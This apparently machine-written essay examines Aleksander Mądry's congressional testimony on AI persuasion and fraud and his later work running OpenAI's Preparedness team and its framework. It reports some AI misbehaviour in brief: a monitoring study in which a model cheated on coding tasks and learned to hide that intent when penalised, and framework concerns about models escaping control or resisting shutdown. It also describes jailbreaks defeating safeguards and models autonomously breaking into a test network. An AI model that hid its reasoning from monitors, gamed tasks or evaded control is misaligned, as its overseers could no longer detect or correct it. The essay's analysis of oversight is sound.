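The third tool came from Mądry's own group. He, Hadi Salman and three colleagues had found a way to "immunize" photos against AI editing. An image-editing model first summarises a photo as a set of numbers. The group exploited the model's adversarial vulnerability by altering the photo very slightly, so that a person would see no difference but the model's summary would match that of a plain grey picture. The model then edits the photo as if it had been given the grey picture, and the result looks obviously fake.

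The idea is clever, but the alteration may not fool a different model or survive compression, and it doesn't protect photos already online. A developer could also train an editing model to ignore such changes, much as Mądry's 2017 method trains a model to resist an attacker. In May 2025, Congress addressed the blackmail directly by making it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including fake ones.

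The last tool certifies where content came from. A camera can attach a digital signature to each photo, which lets anyone check that the file is unchanged. Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI and others support a common standard for such records, called C2PA. But many social media sites strip the record from uploaded pictures, and taking a screenshot also removes it. Mądry imagined that people might one day presume content fake unless it had a certificate. But a missing certificate is very weak evidence that a photo is fake until most genuine photos have one.

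### Labels and AI literacy

Mądry wanted a law requiring companies to label AI-generated content for consumers. He expected it to make covert persuasion harder if people obeyed it. He also worried that people would learn to ignore the labels if they saw too many, as seems to have happened with cookie notices on European websites.

More than 30 US states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. These laws most commonly require a disclaimer. There is no equivalent federal law. In May, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported that 48% of the 33 AI-made advertisements found so far had a disclaimer. By October the project had found 220, and fewer than 30% had one. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated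 political ads*, blame the missing labels on a patchwork of state laws, so the unlabeled ads were not necessarily illegal.

Enforcement can also come too late. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon's secretary of state was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate, had posted AI videos without the required disclosure, but Lockwood had already lost his primary.

Even a label that people see may not do what Mądry hoped. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their comparison with human experts that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. This makes sense if AI persuades mainly with facts and arguments, since these don't depend on who wrote them. A label would do more against impersonation. DeStefano would not have been frightened by a voice labelled as AI, but someone faking a kidnapping is very unlikely to add a label.

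Mądry also called for "AI literacy", which included teaching people to recognise AI and not to treat it as human. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which a brief lesson of this kind helped protect people against political persuasion by AI.

He also offered riskier advice, saying that people should start assuming content is fake until someone proves it real, or at least give unverified content less weight. Giving it less weight is sensible. But if everyone assumed content was fake, a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as easily as a fake one, which is the loss of trust in records that Mądry feared. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may already be tempted to stop believing anything.

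### Should AI companies check their customers, as banks do?

Mądry's most far-reaching proposal drew on laws against money laundering. Companies offering "sufficiently capable" AI services would have to identify their clients, monitor how they used the service, and report suspicious activity to the FBI or another suitable body. They might also have to block that activity.

US banks already work this way. When someone opens an account, the bank checks their name, address, date of birth and identification number. If a transaction looks like a crime, the bank files a confidential report with the Treasury and isn't allowed to tell the customer. The main reason to use a similar system for AI is that it doesn't depend on victims noticing anything. If a company's model writes 50,000 fraudulent messages, the company can see all of them, while a victim may see only one.

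Mądry spent only three sentences on the proposal and didn't explain how to decide what counts as suspicious, which is the hardest part. A request for a tearful message from a kidnapped daughter might come from a scammer, a novelist or a bank training its staff. Banks face the same uncertainty, and they file millions of reports a year because they risk penalties for missing a crime. If an AI company handled a billion conversations a day and its monitoring wrongly flagged one in a million, it would report 1,000 innocent people every day.

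Those people would lose more privacy than a bank's customers do, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, while a bank sees their payments. A subcommittee on human rights might have asked what would happen to a dissident whose government demanded the same reports. Mądry's statement doesn't discuss privacy in this context.

Criminals could also avoid the checks by running an open-weight model on their own computers. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the best of at least 12 draft replies. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, but a campaign could probably build a model to choose between drafts from an open one.

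The supply chain creates another gap, which Mądry was well placed to notice. OpenAI may not know the customers of a start-up that rents its model, and the start-up, which does know them, sees only its own small part of the traffic. A scammer who spread the work across ten start-ups' products might look harmless to each start-up, so the law would have to specify who checks whom at each layer.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version, which would have made cloud computing companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

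AI companies do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI bans accounts it links to scams and influence campaigns, and in 2025 it began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before giving them access to some of its advanced models. Companies largely decide for themselves what to report. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold.

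The shutdown of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 showed that identifying customers could also be used to restrict access by nationality. With bank-style records, the company might have cut off only foreign nationals and kept serving Americans. Those records would also have made it easy for a government to decide which nationalities may use AI.

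## How far did the testimony anticipate his work on frontier risk at OpenAI?

The testimony anticipated only part of Mądry's work at OpenAI. In October 2023 the company put him in charge of a new team that tested its models for four catastrophic dangers. One was persuasion, the subject of his Senate testimony, but he had told Congress little about the other three. His argument about supply chains had almost nothing to do with the new job. OpenAI had been studying all four dangers before he arrived.

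### The Preparedness team

OpenAI announced the team, called Preparedness, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The team would measure and forecast severe dangers from frontier models, the most capable ones, and work on protections against those dangers.

The company also ran a competition for ideas about how someone could misuse its models, with $25,000 in credits for each winner. One winning entry was about setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, and another about finding targets for blackmail and scams. Mądry had raised similar worries in his House and Senate statements. About 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, but OpenAI had put persuasion first in its list of dangers, which may have influenced them.

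Mądry described the job in a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023). One existing team dealt with people exploiting OpenAI's products, and another, called Superalignment, worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness would worry about "bad people doing bad things with AI". He seems to have meant that it would look further ahead than the first team, at how criminals' or terrorists' ability to do harm with AI would change over time.

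### What the framework required

The team's rules appeared on 18 December in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. It would track four kinds:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself, escape from the company's control or do AI research by itself.

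The team would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. For persuasion, a "low" model would be about as convincing as a poor article, a "medium" one would match typical human writing or conversation, and a "high" one would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

Each model would get two ratings per category, one without safeguards and one with them. For the first, the team would test the most dangerous version it knew how to make, including copies fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Three rules followed from the ratings:

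1. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every category with its safeguards on.
2. OpenAI could keep developing a model only if it rated high or lower with safeguards on, although work to make the model safer could continue.
3. If a model rated high or critical without safeguards, OpenAI had to tighten its security so that nobody could steal the model.

OpenAI could therefore still sell a model capable of explaining how to make a biological weapon, provided it reliably refused to do so. OpenAI admitted that its estimates of where each level should begin were "speculative".

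### The Terminator and the one-millisecond war

At the House hearing, Nancy Mace asked Mądry whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or if that was science fiction. He replied that it depended on what counted as catastrophic. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he was "not too worried" about a "Terminator-style scenario", and neither was Eric Schmidt. He was more afraid of companies building AI only for profit and adoption, which he saw as mundane but "very, very corrosive".

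Mądry took the danger of automated warfare more seriously. Schmidt had described a future war in which North Korea attacks the United States and China stops it within one millisecond. He could not see how anyone would build weapons systems reliable enough to fight that fast without human decisions. When Tim Burchett asked Mądry about AI's risks, Mądry included this one and said he was "actually really worried" about it. He feared the preparations for such a war more than the war, because people have no good intuition for how to make something safe when it happens in a millisecond.

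The framework's four categories cover people who misuse a model and models that escape control. None covers an automated defence system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile. In January 2024, while Mądry led the team, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policies, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons.

The Terminator scenario has a rough equivalent in OpenAI's model autonomy category. OpenAI warned that a model that could escape and copy itself would be very hard to control and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. Mądry had not told Mace that this was impossible, and a person can think a danger unlikely and still want to test for it. He said in his December talk that his team had to be able to say when a risk was "not real yet", and needed very good grounds for saying so.

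He made a similar point to senators on 6 December, at a closed forum on AI risk and doomsday scenarios. In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he wanted to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements". But his attention had shifted since March, when he mentioned runaway AI only to set it aside. By December, his team was responsible for measuring how close it was.

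His answer to Mace now looks too relaxed. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from being the Terminator, but they acted without a criminal directing them.

Other people at the House hearing raised risks closer to those in the framework than Mądry did. Schmidt warned that AI could generate "lots of bad viruses" and expected terrorists to use it. Burchett asked about AI-generated cyberattacks. Mace predicted in her closing remarks that AI would be programming AI within five years, "and then what's next?" Of such risks, Mądry mainly raised personalised phishing and harassment, which he mentioned briefly.

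### Persuasion is the closest match

The resemblance to his Senate testimony is much stronger. One of the framework's sample tests is close to the fake Facebook "friend" scenario Mądry described in June 2023. It checks whether long conversations with a digital "friend" change more people's political views when the friend is a model than when it is human. Another test checks whether a model can write a phishing email that gets employees to hand over their login details. OpenAI gave these only as illustrations, with an X in place of each result.

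Two of the framework's precautions also resemble the bank-style checks he had proposed to the Senate: OpenAI would watch for misuse and might limit some models to trusted users. But he had wanted the law to require such checks, with reports going to the authorities. Under the framework, OpenAI would act voluntarily and send the reports to its own managers.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, nine months after Mądry left the team. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

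OpenAI had good reasons to drop the persuasion category as it stood. No experiment can establish whether a chatbot is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". But OpenAI also adopted a general requirement that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which would be hard for persuasion to meet. The "corrosive" effects that Mądry described to Mace are gradual, and each step can look harmless.

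The decision looks harder to defend now that AI has out-argued champion debaters in experiments, since the framework's "medium" level meant being as persuasive as a typical person. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

### From unreliable models to dangerous ones

Mądry stressed measurement in his House testimony and again at OpenAI. In the testimony, he wanted the government to ask companies how anyone would know whether their algorithms were meeting their objectives. In his December talk, he asked how OpenAI could "really know" whether its progress had made the world less safe.

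At OpenAI, however, he and his new team measured the risk that AI might succeed at a terrible task. This was nearly the opposite of his warning to the House that AI might fail at an ordinary task without anyone noticing. A model that gives the wrong instructions for making a virus nine times out of ten is less dangerous because it is so unreliable.

The two kinds of test can also be wrong in opposite directions. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool may overestimate how well it will work on real patients, while OpenAI, testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack, may underestimate what the model would do for a criminal who words the request better.

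The team responded by making the test as hard to pass as it could, searching for the version of the model and the instructions that produced the worst behaviour. This approach owes more to Mądry's research than to his testimony. His 2017 defence for image models also relied on finding the most damaging attack. Both methods depend on how well the search is done, which OpenAI acknowledged by calling its target the "worst known case".

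His research also exposes a weakness in the rules. A rating made with safeguards on is accurate only while the safeguards hold, and people had been getting chatbots to bypass their safeguards since ChatGPT came out. Mądry had told the House that even experts had a very poor understanding of the extent of such problems. A model's rating could therefore go from "medium" to "critical" as soon as someone published a new jailbreak.

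### What happened to the supply chain?

In both jobs, Mądry concentrated on a small number of very large models, but for different reasons. He told the House that base models mattered because so many products would depend on them. By that standard, a mediocre model that thousands of employers use to hire people deserves close attention. It would not under the framework, because a bias against one high school's graduates would not kill anyone or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

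The team planned to test OpenAI's models one at a time, sometimes with tools attached, but not the products that other companies built from them. Mądry still raised the issue in his December talk, saying that people were building the models into larger systems and that this made things "more complicated". But the closest the framework came to addressing it was to list "alerting distribution partners" among the precautions OpenAI might take.

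A criminal could use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code, even if both models had passed their tests. OpenAI can't reasonably test every combination, and often wouldn't know that a combination existed. Someone with a view of the whole market would have to do that testing, which was part of Mądry's case for involving the government.

### Who would decide?

Mądry had told the House that the government could not "abdicate" AI to big technology companies. Under the framework, OpenAI made all the decisions. The Preparedness team would report monthly to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff, which would make recommendations. The company's leaders appointed the group's members and could act without consulting them. The chief executive or a delegate would make the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

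OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check the results, but the advisory group would normally decide how often they did so. Governments might get access to models for testing but had no say in the outcome.

An audience member at the December talk objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees would have a clear selection bias. Mądry called this a good point and said he disliked groupthink. He replied that the group existed to guide the company's own decisions, that it would also hear from outsiders, and that OpenAI was helping to build the new field of outside auditing. He also hoped to publish some version of the monthly reports. Even with these measures, OpenAI would still make the final decision.

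In the framework, OpenAI answered some of the questions he had wanted Congress to ask. Anyone could now read what the company was testing for and what results were supposed to stop a release, and could complain if it broke its own rules. But he had also wanted the government to help choose the objectives. In June he had proposed new legal duties for AI companies, whereas in his December statement to senators he described OpenAI's plans and asked for no legislation. He was speaking for the company by then, and he may have said more in person.

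### How much of the framework was his?

Neither the December statement nor the talk mentions his earlier testimony. The clearest echo is a single word he used about AI's benefits, which he described as "hardly preordained" to the House and "not pre-ordained" to his audience in December.

OpenAI published the framework without naming its authors, and Mądry said that "the whole company took part in shaping" the section on how to make decisions. Most of the ideas also have an earlier source:

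- OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, which came out six days after the House hearing, already covered cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and influence campaigns. It also described tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that one of his greatest concerns was AI's ability to persuade people in one-to-one conversations. This was four weeks before Mądry gave the Senate a similar warning.
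- OpenAI and other leading companies made voluntary safety commitments in July, and the company linked the new team to them. It also described the team and the same four dangers in OpenAI's update for the UK summit, so there was outside pressure to have a plan.
- Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September, with levels of danger that required stronger and stronger safeguards. OpenAI credited such policies in its framework.

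OpenAI would therefore probably have produced something similar without him. Altman's testimony weakens the case that persuasion was Mądry's personal contribution, even though Anthropic's policy had no threshold for it. Mądry more likely influenced the method, especially the insistence on testing the worst version of a model that anyone could find.

### Why did he leave the team?

Mądry ran Preparedness for only about nine months after OpenAI announced it. In July 2024, the company moved him to research on AI reasoning. OpenAI told its staff this was a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new role appeared much less prominent than his old one.

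Altman said Mądry was working on a "very important research project", Reuters (2024) reported. Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over the team as part of "unifying our safety work", Altman wrote in a post on X quoted by Verdict.

There is no public evidence that Mądry had clashed with anyone before OpenAI reassigned him, though the timing looked bad. In May, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A group of Democratic senators also wrote to Altman with questions about safety, but their letter can't have caused the reassignment, because it came less than a week afterwards, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

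OpenAI said that he would still do core safety work, and at least one paper supports this. He was a co-author of *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They used one model to detect when another was cheating on programming tasks. Monitoring the second model's written reasoning worked much better than monitoring only its actions. When they penalised that model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Google's accident with Gemini had a similar result. The paper is closer than anything in the framework is to what Mądry told the House about untrustworthy explanations.

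Mądry resigned from OpenAI in May 2026, but by late October he was returning. La Nación linked his return to growing concern about how fast AI was advancing.

### How OpenAI uses the framework now

The framework has outlasted several people in Mądry's old job. Fortune reported that OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at the end of 2025, and that Altman wrote that models were "starting to present some real challenges". The company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

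Whether the Preparedness team still exists is disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded Preparedness at the end of that month, which OpenAI denied. Both sides accept that different senior people are responsible for different dangers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI listed these dangers as cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, which are the three categories of the 2025 framework. It said the leaders responsible for them all report to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

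Splitting the work by subject assigns each danger to a specialist, but it may make dangers that span subjects easier to miss, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape.

OpenAI's most serious rating so far is for cyberattacks, where it rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported that rating in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks cost a median of $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

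The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. This distinction allows OpenAI to sell a model rated "Critical". Under the 2023 rules, the model's safeguards would have had to lower that rating two levels, to medium, before release. The 2025 version replaced that requirement with a judgment about whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

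The new wording is more honest in one respect, since nobody had a precise way to calculate a rating with safeguards on. But it gives the company more room to approve its own products. OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Mądry had warned Mace about this kind of commercial pressure.

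Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI halted the training of an advanced model in August 2026 and said it was slowing development and releases because of concerns about security and alignment. OpenAI had described such a pause in its 2023 framework as a last resort that might be necessary.

### Could he still be independent?

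Mądry testified before the House as an academic and was working for OpenAI within about three months. He told members that the government should question AI companies before regulating them, advice most AI companies would welcome. If he was already discussing a job with one of them, the members should have been told.

The rest of his testimony makes it hard to believe that he was trying to please a future employer. He told the House that it was dangerous for the economy to depend on a few suppliers, and his main example was OpenAI. He disclosed his new job to the Senate in a footnote and proposed rules that would have cost the company money. The greater concern is that Congress then lost an expert who could criticise OpenAI freely, and few others had the knowledge to replace him.

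The best defence of his decision is that he could not have done the work anywhere else. Schmidt had told the House that universities lacked access to the largest models. To apply the framework, a team needs unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and copies trained to be as dangerous as possible. In mid-2023, no government body was set up to do this, and a professor could do it only if a company agreed.

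But having access at OpenAI did not mean Mądry had power there. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that they did not think special corporate structures would fix this. OpenAI's leaders could reassign Mądry like any other employee, and a month later they moved him to another job.

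In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks*). The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Either way, the firings give their colleagues a reason to be careful about what they say.

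Some positions fall between academia and industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person committee that can halt OpenAI's releases. He has more authority than Mądry had and keeps his university post, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The UK institute is even more independent, because OpenAI can't fire or reassign the institute's staff if it dislikes their results, although it could refuse to let them test the next model. The institute's tests of the Astra models show that outsiders can now do some of the work that Mądry had to join a company to do.
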